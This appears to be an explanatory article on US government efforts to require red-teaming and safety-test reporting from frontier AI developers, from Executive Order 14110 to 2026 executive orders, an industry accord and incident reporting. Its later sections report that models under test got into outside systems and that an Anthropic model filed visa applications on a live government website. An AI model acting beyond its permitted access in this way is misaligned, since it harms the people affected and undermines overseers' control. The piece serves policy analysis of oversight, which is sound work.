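# Government mandates for red-teaming and safety test sharing by developers of advanced AI models

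## What is red-teaming, and what can a government require of it?

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses in an AI model. Developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, have done it voluntarily for years. Since 2023, governments have tried to require it and to make developers share what their testers find. Governments worry that a model might, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into computer networks on a large scale, and that only its developer might be in a position to know.

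The efforts differ widely in legal force. Some have produced statutes, but many exist only as bills. Others are executive-branch requests, which a company can refuse without breaking the law, or pledges that companies have made about their own conduct.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea of a red team to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game developed in the early nineteenth century by a Prussian lieutenant, Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, and his son. Blue pieces represented Prussia and red ones the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which the red side played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

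The practice spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, began using such teams to attack classified systems. The attackers work for the organisation they attack and report to it afterwards so that it can fix the weaknesses they exploited.

Red-teaming came to AI later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested that red-teaming AI technologies would be generally beneficial. Microsoft formed its AI red team the same year, according to Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

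The term entered US federal policy that autumn through the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), since rescinded. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". These flaws included discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and potential for misuse.

That definition is broad, and researchers have not agreed on a narrower one. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the boundaries of the practice in AI as still "fuzzy". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes that anyone planning an exercise first decide what to test, which attacker to imitate, what kind of weakness to look for, and how to judge success. A law that requires a company to "red-team" its model without specifying anything further leaves all of those decisions to the company.

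### Benchmarks, red teams and tests of safeguards

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of questions or tasks, so the scores are comparable. Members of a red team work without a fixed list, trying something and then changing their approach based on how the model responds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who draw on Microsoft's red-teaming of more than 100 products, argue that safety benchmarks can measure only the kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, while a red team can find new ones. Red-teaming takes a lot of human effort, though software can do part of the work. Microsoft's team uses its own program, PyRIT, to generate variants of an attack, send them to a model and score the replies. But the team still relies on specialists to judge answers in fields such as medicine or chemical weapons.

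Red-teaming can also produce a number, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the model to misbehave. If 12 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 6%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) warn in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that the rate describes a single session and may differ if the test is repeated. They add that using it to compare different applications can mislead, because it depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose. An official who receives only the rate, without the attempts behind it, therefore learns little.

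Safeguards are the protections around a dangerous ability, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, or filters that block its answers. A capability test establishes whether the model could help with, for example, a cyberattack at all, while a safeguard test establishes whether an ordinary or determined user could get that help from it. A model that refuses every dangerous request may be incapable of fulfilling them, or it may be capable but well guarded, which is more worrying if somebody steals the model or finds a way around the safeguards. Red-teaming can test both capabilities and safeguards. *Reality Check* (2025) lists checking whether existing safety measures work among the uses of red-teaming, since a red team can simulate real-world use and a static benchmark can't.

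Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Microsoft's testers examined an application that used generative AI to process videos. The testers found that it relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file to make the service access internal resources that outsiders should not be able to reach. The service's operators updated FFmpeg and moved it into an environment isolated from the network.

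The flaw in this case was in ordinary software next to the model, so a red team that tested only the model would have missed it. Its cause and fix were also known, which is often untrue of flaws in the model itself. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small change to the code often closes a conventional security hole, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied doctored images that fool image-recognition models, with little progress on making the models robust. A developer can usually make an attack harder, through further training or extra filters, and then have the red team test the model again. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several such rounds.

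### The duties inside the word "mandate"

When a politician calls for mandatory red-teaming, the demand could be any of the following, which run roughly from the lightest to the heaviest.

1. Run tests. The developer has to red-team its model, and nobody outside the company need hear about it.
2. Keep records. The developer writes down what its testers tried, what they found and what it changed, so that an investigator can read the file if something goes wrong.
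3. Report the results to an agency. Officials now learn of the findings as a matter of course, though they see only the tests that the developer chose to run.
4. Publish the results. Customers, rivals and independent researchers can check them. So can would-be attackers, which is the usual argument for letting companies black out parts.
5. Give officials access to the model. Government staff run tests of their own and no longer have to take the developer's word.
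6. Submit to an independent audit. An outside assessor checks whether the developer does what it promised in its safety framework, its written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks.
7. Obtain approval before release. A regulator can say no, as drug regulators can with a new medicine.

Only approval routinely gives a government the power to stop a release in advance. The measures above it on the list work by informing people, who may then embarrass the company, sue it, penalise it or write a stricter law.

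This ordering is approximate, and a heavier duty doesn't always include the lighter ones. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report red-team results, but until the government issued testing guidance, they had to report only the results of relevant tests they had chosen to run. Similarly, if an auditor's job is to check whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework can pass by following it.

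Government access to AI models requires officials who know how to test them, and most examples come from two government institutes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the federal standards agency NIST. It evaluates frontier models, often before release, under agreements with their developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests leading models before and after release. It was also originally called the AI Safety Institute, and the government announced its new name and a stronger focus on security in February 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

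NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations. It also states that developers frequently supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill for access. Giving officials access does not by itself inform the public. By November 2026, the US center, CAISI, had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

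### Two meanings of "high risk"

A law also has to specify who must comply, and the phrase "high risk" can confuse this because people use it to mean two different things.

One is a powerful general model, which Executive Order 14110 called a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large model, trained on broad data and useful across many fields, that performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples included substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The danger comes from the model's capabilities, regardless of who uses it.

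The other is a system that helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a flat or a course of treatment. The same executive order covered these systems separately, under civil rights, and warned about AI that deepens discrimination "from hiring to housing to healthcare". The usual legal term for them is "high-risk systems", and their danger comes from how they are used. A program that ranks job applicants can be small, cheap and many years out of date and still reject qualified people because of their sex or race.

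The categories overlap when a company builds a hiring tool on top of a frontier model. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly note that the same language model could help someone with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the second use carries far more risk. But the tests for the two categories have little in common, so a duty written for one will do little to address the other. A developer testing whether a model could help with a weapon needs biologists or chemists who try to extract that help. Testing whether a screening tool discriminates means comparing its decisions across groups of applicants, which takes statistics and a good sample and may not involve an adversary.

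### Training compute as a dividing line

Legislators can define high-risk systems by their uses, such as hiring, credit, and health care. Frontier models can be used for almost anything, so many laws define them by a measure of size instead. This is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

A standard approximation needs only two figures. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training text. Then:

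training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting. As the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. (Some models switch on only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. For those, only the active ones go into the formula.)

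Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act, and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in Executive Order 14110, so the same model can fall under one government's rules but not another's. The developer would have to train a model with the same number of parameters on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

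Legislators like training compute as a measure for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it before training starts because they have to plan for the chips, whereas a dangerous-capability test requires a finished model and its result depends on the testers' skill. An inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Training at this scale is also very expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies without naming them. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable.

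Training compute is only a loose guide to capability, though. Training methods improve, so a later model below the threshold can match an earlier one above it. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which passes on much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Letting a finished model reason for longer can improve its results without adding to the training total. A general threshold can also miss specialised models, so Executive Order 14110 set a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. That threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure. Both figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the order also required the Secretary to update regularly.

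## What did the first US mandate require, and what came of it?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, a few months after leading AI companies made voluntary promises to the White House about testing. Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies, on subjects ranging from civil rights to the screening of synthetic DNA purchases. But Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from private companies, including the results of their red-teaming.

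### What companies had to report

The Secretary had 90 days to impose the requirement. It applied to any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, so a company could have to report before it had trained anything.

The Biden administration's definition of these models included both dangerous abilities and a minimum size of "at least tens of billions of parameters". Because nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, in practice the interim compute thresholds, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for biological models, determined who had to report.

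Companies had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training runs and how they protected those runs from sophisticated attackers. They also had to disclose who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they guarded the weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to strip out its safeguards. Companies also had to share red-team results and describe what they had done to improve those results.

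The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for red-teaming, and it tied the reports to those guidelines. In the meantime companies had to share the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on a short list of subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
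- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

A company that had never tested for self-replication therefore had nothing to report about it. It is unclear whether NIST's guidelines would have changed this. The order required companies to report a model's performance in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". This could mean that companies had to run these tests, or only that they had to report the results if they did.

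A separate duty fell on the owners of large computing clusters, whether or not they trained models themselves. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The interim definition covered machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At that speed, reaching the model threshold would take:

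10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real training runs fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed. At 40% of it, the same run would take 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore identified facilities that could produce a reportable model within weeks. It also gave officials a way to check on developers, because a company that did not report a training run would still have needed a cluster, and the cluster's owner had to report it.

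Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. Biden's letter to Congress, printed as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites a different legal basis for this part, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with foreign threats.

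Section 4.2 did not let officials block or delay a release. A company could have reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons, released it the next day, and still complied. The company also did not have to tell the public, give government testers access, or hire an auditor.

### Why the order relied on a wartime supply law

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but needs a statute to make demands on a private company. Congress had passed no such statute on frontier models, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War.

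The Act mostly concerns supply. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a factory's other orders, and expand production with loans and subsidies. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes how later presidents stretched it. Gerald Ford used it to speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, Jimmy Carter to fund research into synthetic fuels, and Donald Trump to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic.

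The Act also lets the president require reports and records from any person where this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, already surveyed industries under this power.

The Bureau explained how it applied to AI in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already use AI models, and more powerful ones could improve their products. The government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models and whether to stimulate their development. It also needed to know how developers had tested their models, since an unreliable one in a military product could get people killed,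 and how well they had protected the models against manipulation. Officials also needed to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, since foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons.

The early steps of this argument describe a fairly ordinary industrial survey. The last step is more of a stretch, because it concerns what a product might enable an enemy to do more than what American industry can supply. The Bureau connected the two by arguing that the findings would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter those abilities.

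Mehra thinks the entire reporting requirement went beyond the Act. He concedes that the information clause gives the president "significant discretion", but argues that this discretion must serve the Act's purpose, which is to make sure that critical goods are available for defence. AI was not in short supply. Mehra argues that the order was meant to gather "abstract knowledge" to deal with speculative harms, and that the reports looked more useful for designing future regulation than for producing anything. He adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to read a statute as granting powers of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly meant to grant them.

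Part of this criticism is misplaced. To show that the reporting rules had vague social aims, Mehra quotes passages about fraud, bias, job losses and the labelling of AI content, but these come from the order's opening sections. The stated purpose of Section 4.2, which contains the reporting rules, is the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence, and the tests it lists concern weapons, hacking and models that spread by themselves. The suspicion about future regulation is better supported. Under Section 4.4, the Secretary of Homeland Security was to recommend ways of regulating models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including requirements for safety evaluations.

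The two sides are also closer than they first appear. Mehra expects that courts would let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, so the two sides disagree over how closely this particular order tied its questions to defence. Section 4.2 looks defensible as a survey of a small industry. It would have been much harder to read a clause about industry studies as a power to order specific tests or hold back a release, which may be why the order required only reporting. President Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the question.

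### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that major AI developers and providers of computing power responded.

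The public has never seen the answers. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the companies had run, what the results were, or whether anyone in government acted on them.

NIST published only part of its guidance. In July 2024, its AI Safety Institute released a draft of a voluntary guide to managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It released a revised draft in January 2025, days before the revocation.

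In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn the single January survey into a regular requirement. The Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the January survey a "pilot survey" and quotes Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, as saying the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology".

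Under the proposal, a company would have had to email the Bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a large cluster, or planning to do either within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

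The proposal also revised the thresholds. It adopted the usual way of counting operations, treated fine-tuning as training, and planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data. For clusters, the Bureau raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second but dropped the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre, so a company could no longer have avoided the duty by spreading a cluster over several sites.

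The proposed rule also dropped the executive order's link between red-teaming results and NIST's guidance. Companies would have reported performance in "relevant AI red-team testing" and chosen the tests themselves. But the rule added a topic that is not in section 4.2, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models or to national security concerns. Officials could have used this to ask a company why it had not tested for something, but they could not have made it run the test.

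Although it had already surveyed the industry, the Bureau estimated only that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The Bureau had not issued a final rule when the administration changed.

### Did any model cross the threshold in time?

While the order was in force, probably no general-purpose model available to the public had exceeded 10^26 operations of training compute. The research group Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and estimates the training compute of each. According to its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, the month after the order was revoked.

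Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, well above the order's threshold of 10^26. Among models released while the order was in force, the highest estimate is 5.0 × 10^25, half the threshold, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model are both 3.8 × 10^25.

These figures are rough, because most developers don't disclose their training compute. When Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Gemini figure rests partly on that method, and if it is too low by that factor, the model's true figure would be 1.1 × 10^26, just above the threshold. Epoch AI gives no figure for some systems from late 2024, including OpenAI's o1. The Bureau wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but its notice cites Epoch AI for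 this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The order also applied to more models than release dates suggest. Training a model of Grok-3's size takes weeks or months, and further training and testing follow before release. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, so it was almost certainly in training while the Biden order was in force, and xAI would have had to report its plans to the government. It is not publicly known whether xAI did so.

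At least one developer did pass the lower threshold for biological models. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up that builds models of proteins, announced in June 2024 that it had trained its ESM3 model with more than 10^24 operations, at least ten times that threshold.

For most of the time it was in force, the order covered plans and computing clusters far more than finished models, partly because it was meant to catch the next generation of models early. Later it would have covered many more finished models. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as its low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. If the Commerce Department had wanted reports on only the most capable models, it would have had to keep raising the threshold.

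### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the AI order as item (ggg). The reasons given at the top of the document concern diversity programmes, the border and "climate extremism", and do not mention AI.

Reasons specific to AI followed three days later. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) describes existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), states more bluntly that the Biden order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and that its "unnecessarily burdensome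 requirements" would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership.

Neither document discusses the red-team reports or puts a figure on the burden. Mehra also expected significant costs but gave no figures. The Bureau estimated that its proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one employee. This is the regulator's own estimate, and it covers paperwork but not product delays, but it is still small for companies that could afford training runs of this size. The complaint is easier to understand as an objection to the whole order, which required much more than these reports, or to where reporting might lead.

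Executive Order 14179 also required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Where they could not do this immediately, they had to grant every available exemption. The rules on foreign cloud customers also no longer had a presidential instruction behind them. However, the national emergency on which they were based, declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, "remains in effect", according to Trump's March letter to Congress, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

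The proposed reporting rule was still listed under "Final Rule Stage" in September 2025, nearly eight months after the revocation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). The proposed rule was not binding, and its listing is weak evidence of what the Bureau intended, because the same heading included a plan to rescind a different Biden-era AI rule. However, the Bureau's power to survey industry came from a 2012 executive order that was not on Trump's list of revoked orders. So on the Bureau's own reading of the law, the revocation removed the instruction to question AI developers but not the authority to do it.

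## What does the US executive branch ask of developers now?

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, ending the federal demand for red-team results, but federal officials kept testing frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2026 the administration also ordered a process for early government access to models with strong hacking abilities, got six companies to sign a safety pledge, and told the whole industry to report incidents. Most of these measures are requests. The only measure that clearly bound a developer was an export-control directive against Anthropic, which has since ended.

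### Testing by agreement

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. These gave it access to both companies' major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five.

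These agreements go further than the Biden order did in one respect, because CAISI's staff can run their own tests, often on versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. But the Biden order was compulsory. A developer that withdrew from its agreement with CAISI would break no statute, and CAISI cannot block a release, whatever the test results.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the original agreements had two gaps. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and they left out some frontier developers. The May agreements added three more companies, but not Meta. The public still learns very little, and even less since CAISI stopped publishing its research.

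### Executive Order 14409

The administration's interest in early access grew after alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. Politico published a leaked draft of a White House executive order on 22 May 2026, and Trump postponed the signing that month. On 2 June he signed a text nearly identical to the leak, according to Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*.

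The main change from the draft to the signed order was to cut the time the government could have a model before other outside users from up to 90 days to up to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST, to the officials who must be consulted. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the overall result as more favorable to business.

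The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a process with roughly these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's hacking abilities using a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is above the threshold.
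3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Every step is voluntary for the developer. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered only three days of access would still be following the framework. But the period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so the government could have more than 30 days to study a model before its general release if the developer leaves the government's access in place.

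Order 14409 selects models by a measured ability, which is closer to what officials care about than the training compute that Biden's order relied on in practice. But the only ability that counts is hacking. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although biological weapons came first on the Biden order's list of subjects. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security.

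The threshold is also secret. The order does not define a covered frontier model, and it leaves agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The Biden order gave a training compute figure that anyone could compare with a model's estimated compute. Only a small group can check whether the NSA has set its threshold sensibly and whether it treats rival developers alike.

Biden needed the Defense Production Act because his order imposed requirements on companies. Trump's order imposes none, so it cites no particular statute and rests on the president's general authority over federal agencies. It required the agencies to develop the benchmark and design the voluntary framework within 60 days, by 1 August 2026.

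Section 3, which contains the framework, ends with a clause stating that the section can't be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the order repeats this assurance and contrasts it with the Biden administration's "top-down regulatory approach". But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, not their powers under other laws. It also doesn't mention compulsory testing or reporting, which a government can impose without requiring a licence. A president can also amend an executive order at any time.

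The Congressional Research Service says the framework could miss a dangerous model because a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the problem. It also warns that federal systems would become a target because they would hold sensitive details about the most capable models and about weaknesses in software. The order came with no new money, and the Service says it is unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmark.

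In return, developers can work more closely with the defence and civilian agencies that know the most about attacks, although they may also face more probing questions about their training data, model design and red-team results. Three days after the order, Trump issued a related memorandum, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The officials who would examine a model may therefore also be its customers. The memorandum also directs the agencies to work with industry to help protect data centres, possibly through joint testing.

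### The export-control directive

On 12 June 2026, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much stronger power, issuing an export-control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Congressional Research Service wrote in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Export controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and know-how to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Companies that violate them risk fines and prosecution, so the directive was binding, unlike anything in Order 14409. It did not contradict the order's text, because the clause against licensing covers only the order's own framework. The directive is harder to reconcile with the order's stated policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector".

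A directive of this kind is also a poor substitute for a testing law. It can keep a model away from users, but it doesn't specify which tests to run, who should see the results, or what result would be good enough. It applies to one company at a time, and other developers can only guess what would trigger the next one.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the measure affects industry's compliance with the voluntary framework. A developer might join the framework to show good faith and avoid similar treatment, or it might show officials less because it concludes that revealing a dangerous ability is the quickest way to lose access to its own market. Which effect is stronger depends on whether companies expect officials to treat a worrying test result as a problem to fix or as a reason to shut the product down, and the administration did both within two weeks.

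In September 2026 the administration made a smaller request, asking developers to let US agencies test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. The British institute also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, so neither government can insist on going first. The order matters most when a release is close, because whoever tests second has less time to test and the developer has less time to act on the findings.

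### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives at the White House after several developers had disclosed that models being tested had got into outside systems. He and six of the executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not on the list.

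The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as intended) during training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
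3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This covers more subjects than Order 14409, which is only about hacking, and it includes an outside check. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the four layers do not include sending safety test results to the government or publishing them. An auditor could therefore report serious failures to the committee without officials finding out.

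The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that lawmakers or regulators might eventually make the four steps compulsory, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. On the same day, Trump promised he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology.

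It is unclear how much the accord changed, since Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already doing some of these things in some form or had previously promised to. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told them that the accord was an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, instead wanted legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers that drives unsafe decisions.

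The signatories also disagreed about the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The signatures may still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers, and it has long treated broken public promises as deception. A company that announced outside audits and never commissioned any could therefore face FTC action. A promise of "robust internal controls" is much harder to enforce, because almost any company can argue that it has some.

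The same day, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order does not require anyone to test AI systems. Federal documents since then use "super intelligence" to mean AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

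The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: the security of computer systems and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

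*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. That body can fine or expel its members, and expulsion is a serious penalty because federal law requires most brokers to belong. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could discipline only companies that consented to it.

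### Is incident reporting mandatory?

Before that meeting, on 9 October, the Force declared that AI companies must report security incidents involving their models and fix them. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications on a live government website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the declaration. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of that report, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the Force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. In the following week, its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

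Aydogan also reports that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) calls the notice a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

A task force created by the president can't make something mandatory for a private company without a statute, and Aydogan's account of the notice mentions none. Biden's lawyers faced the same problem. The Defense Production Act is one candidate, since the Commerce Department's authority to survey industry outlasted the Biden order. But a survey under that Act is a formal document with questions and a deadline, and the Act provides penalties for refusing to answer. A statement given to a news outlet has none of these features. If a company kept quiet about an incident, the government could embarrass it, stop buying from it or investigate it under some other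 law, but it's unclear what federal duty the company would have broken.

The notice is also vague about timing. Companies must report immediately, but they can report only what they have noticed. In one case that Anthropic disclosed, the company took about two months to detect what its model had done. Counting the reporting time from detection gives companies little reason to look harder for incidents, while counting it from the incident would punish them for things they did not know about.

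### What counts as an incident

On 16 October, the day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices include more precise definitions, and *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains the main terms.

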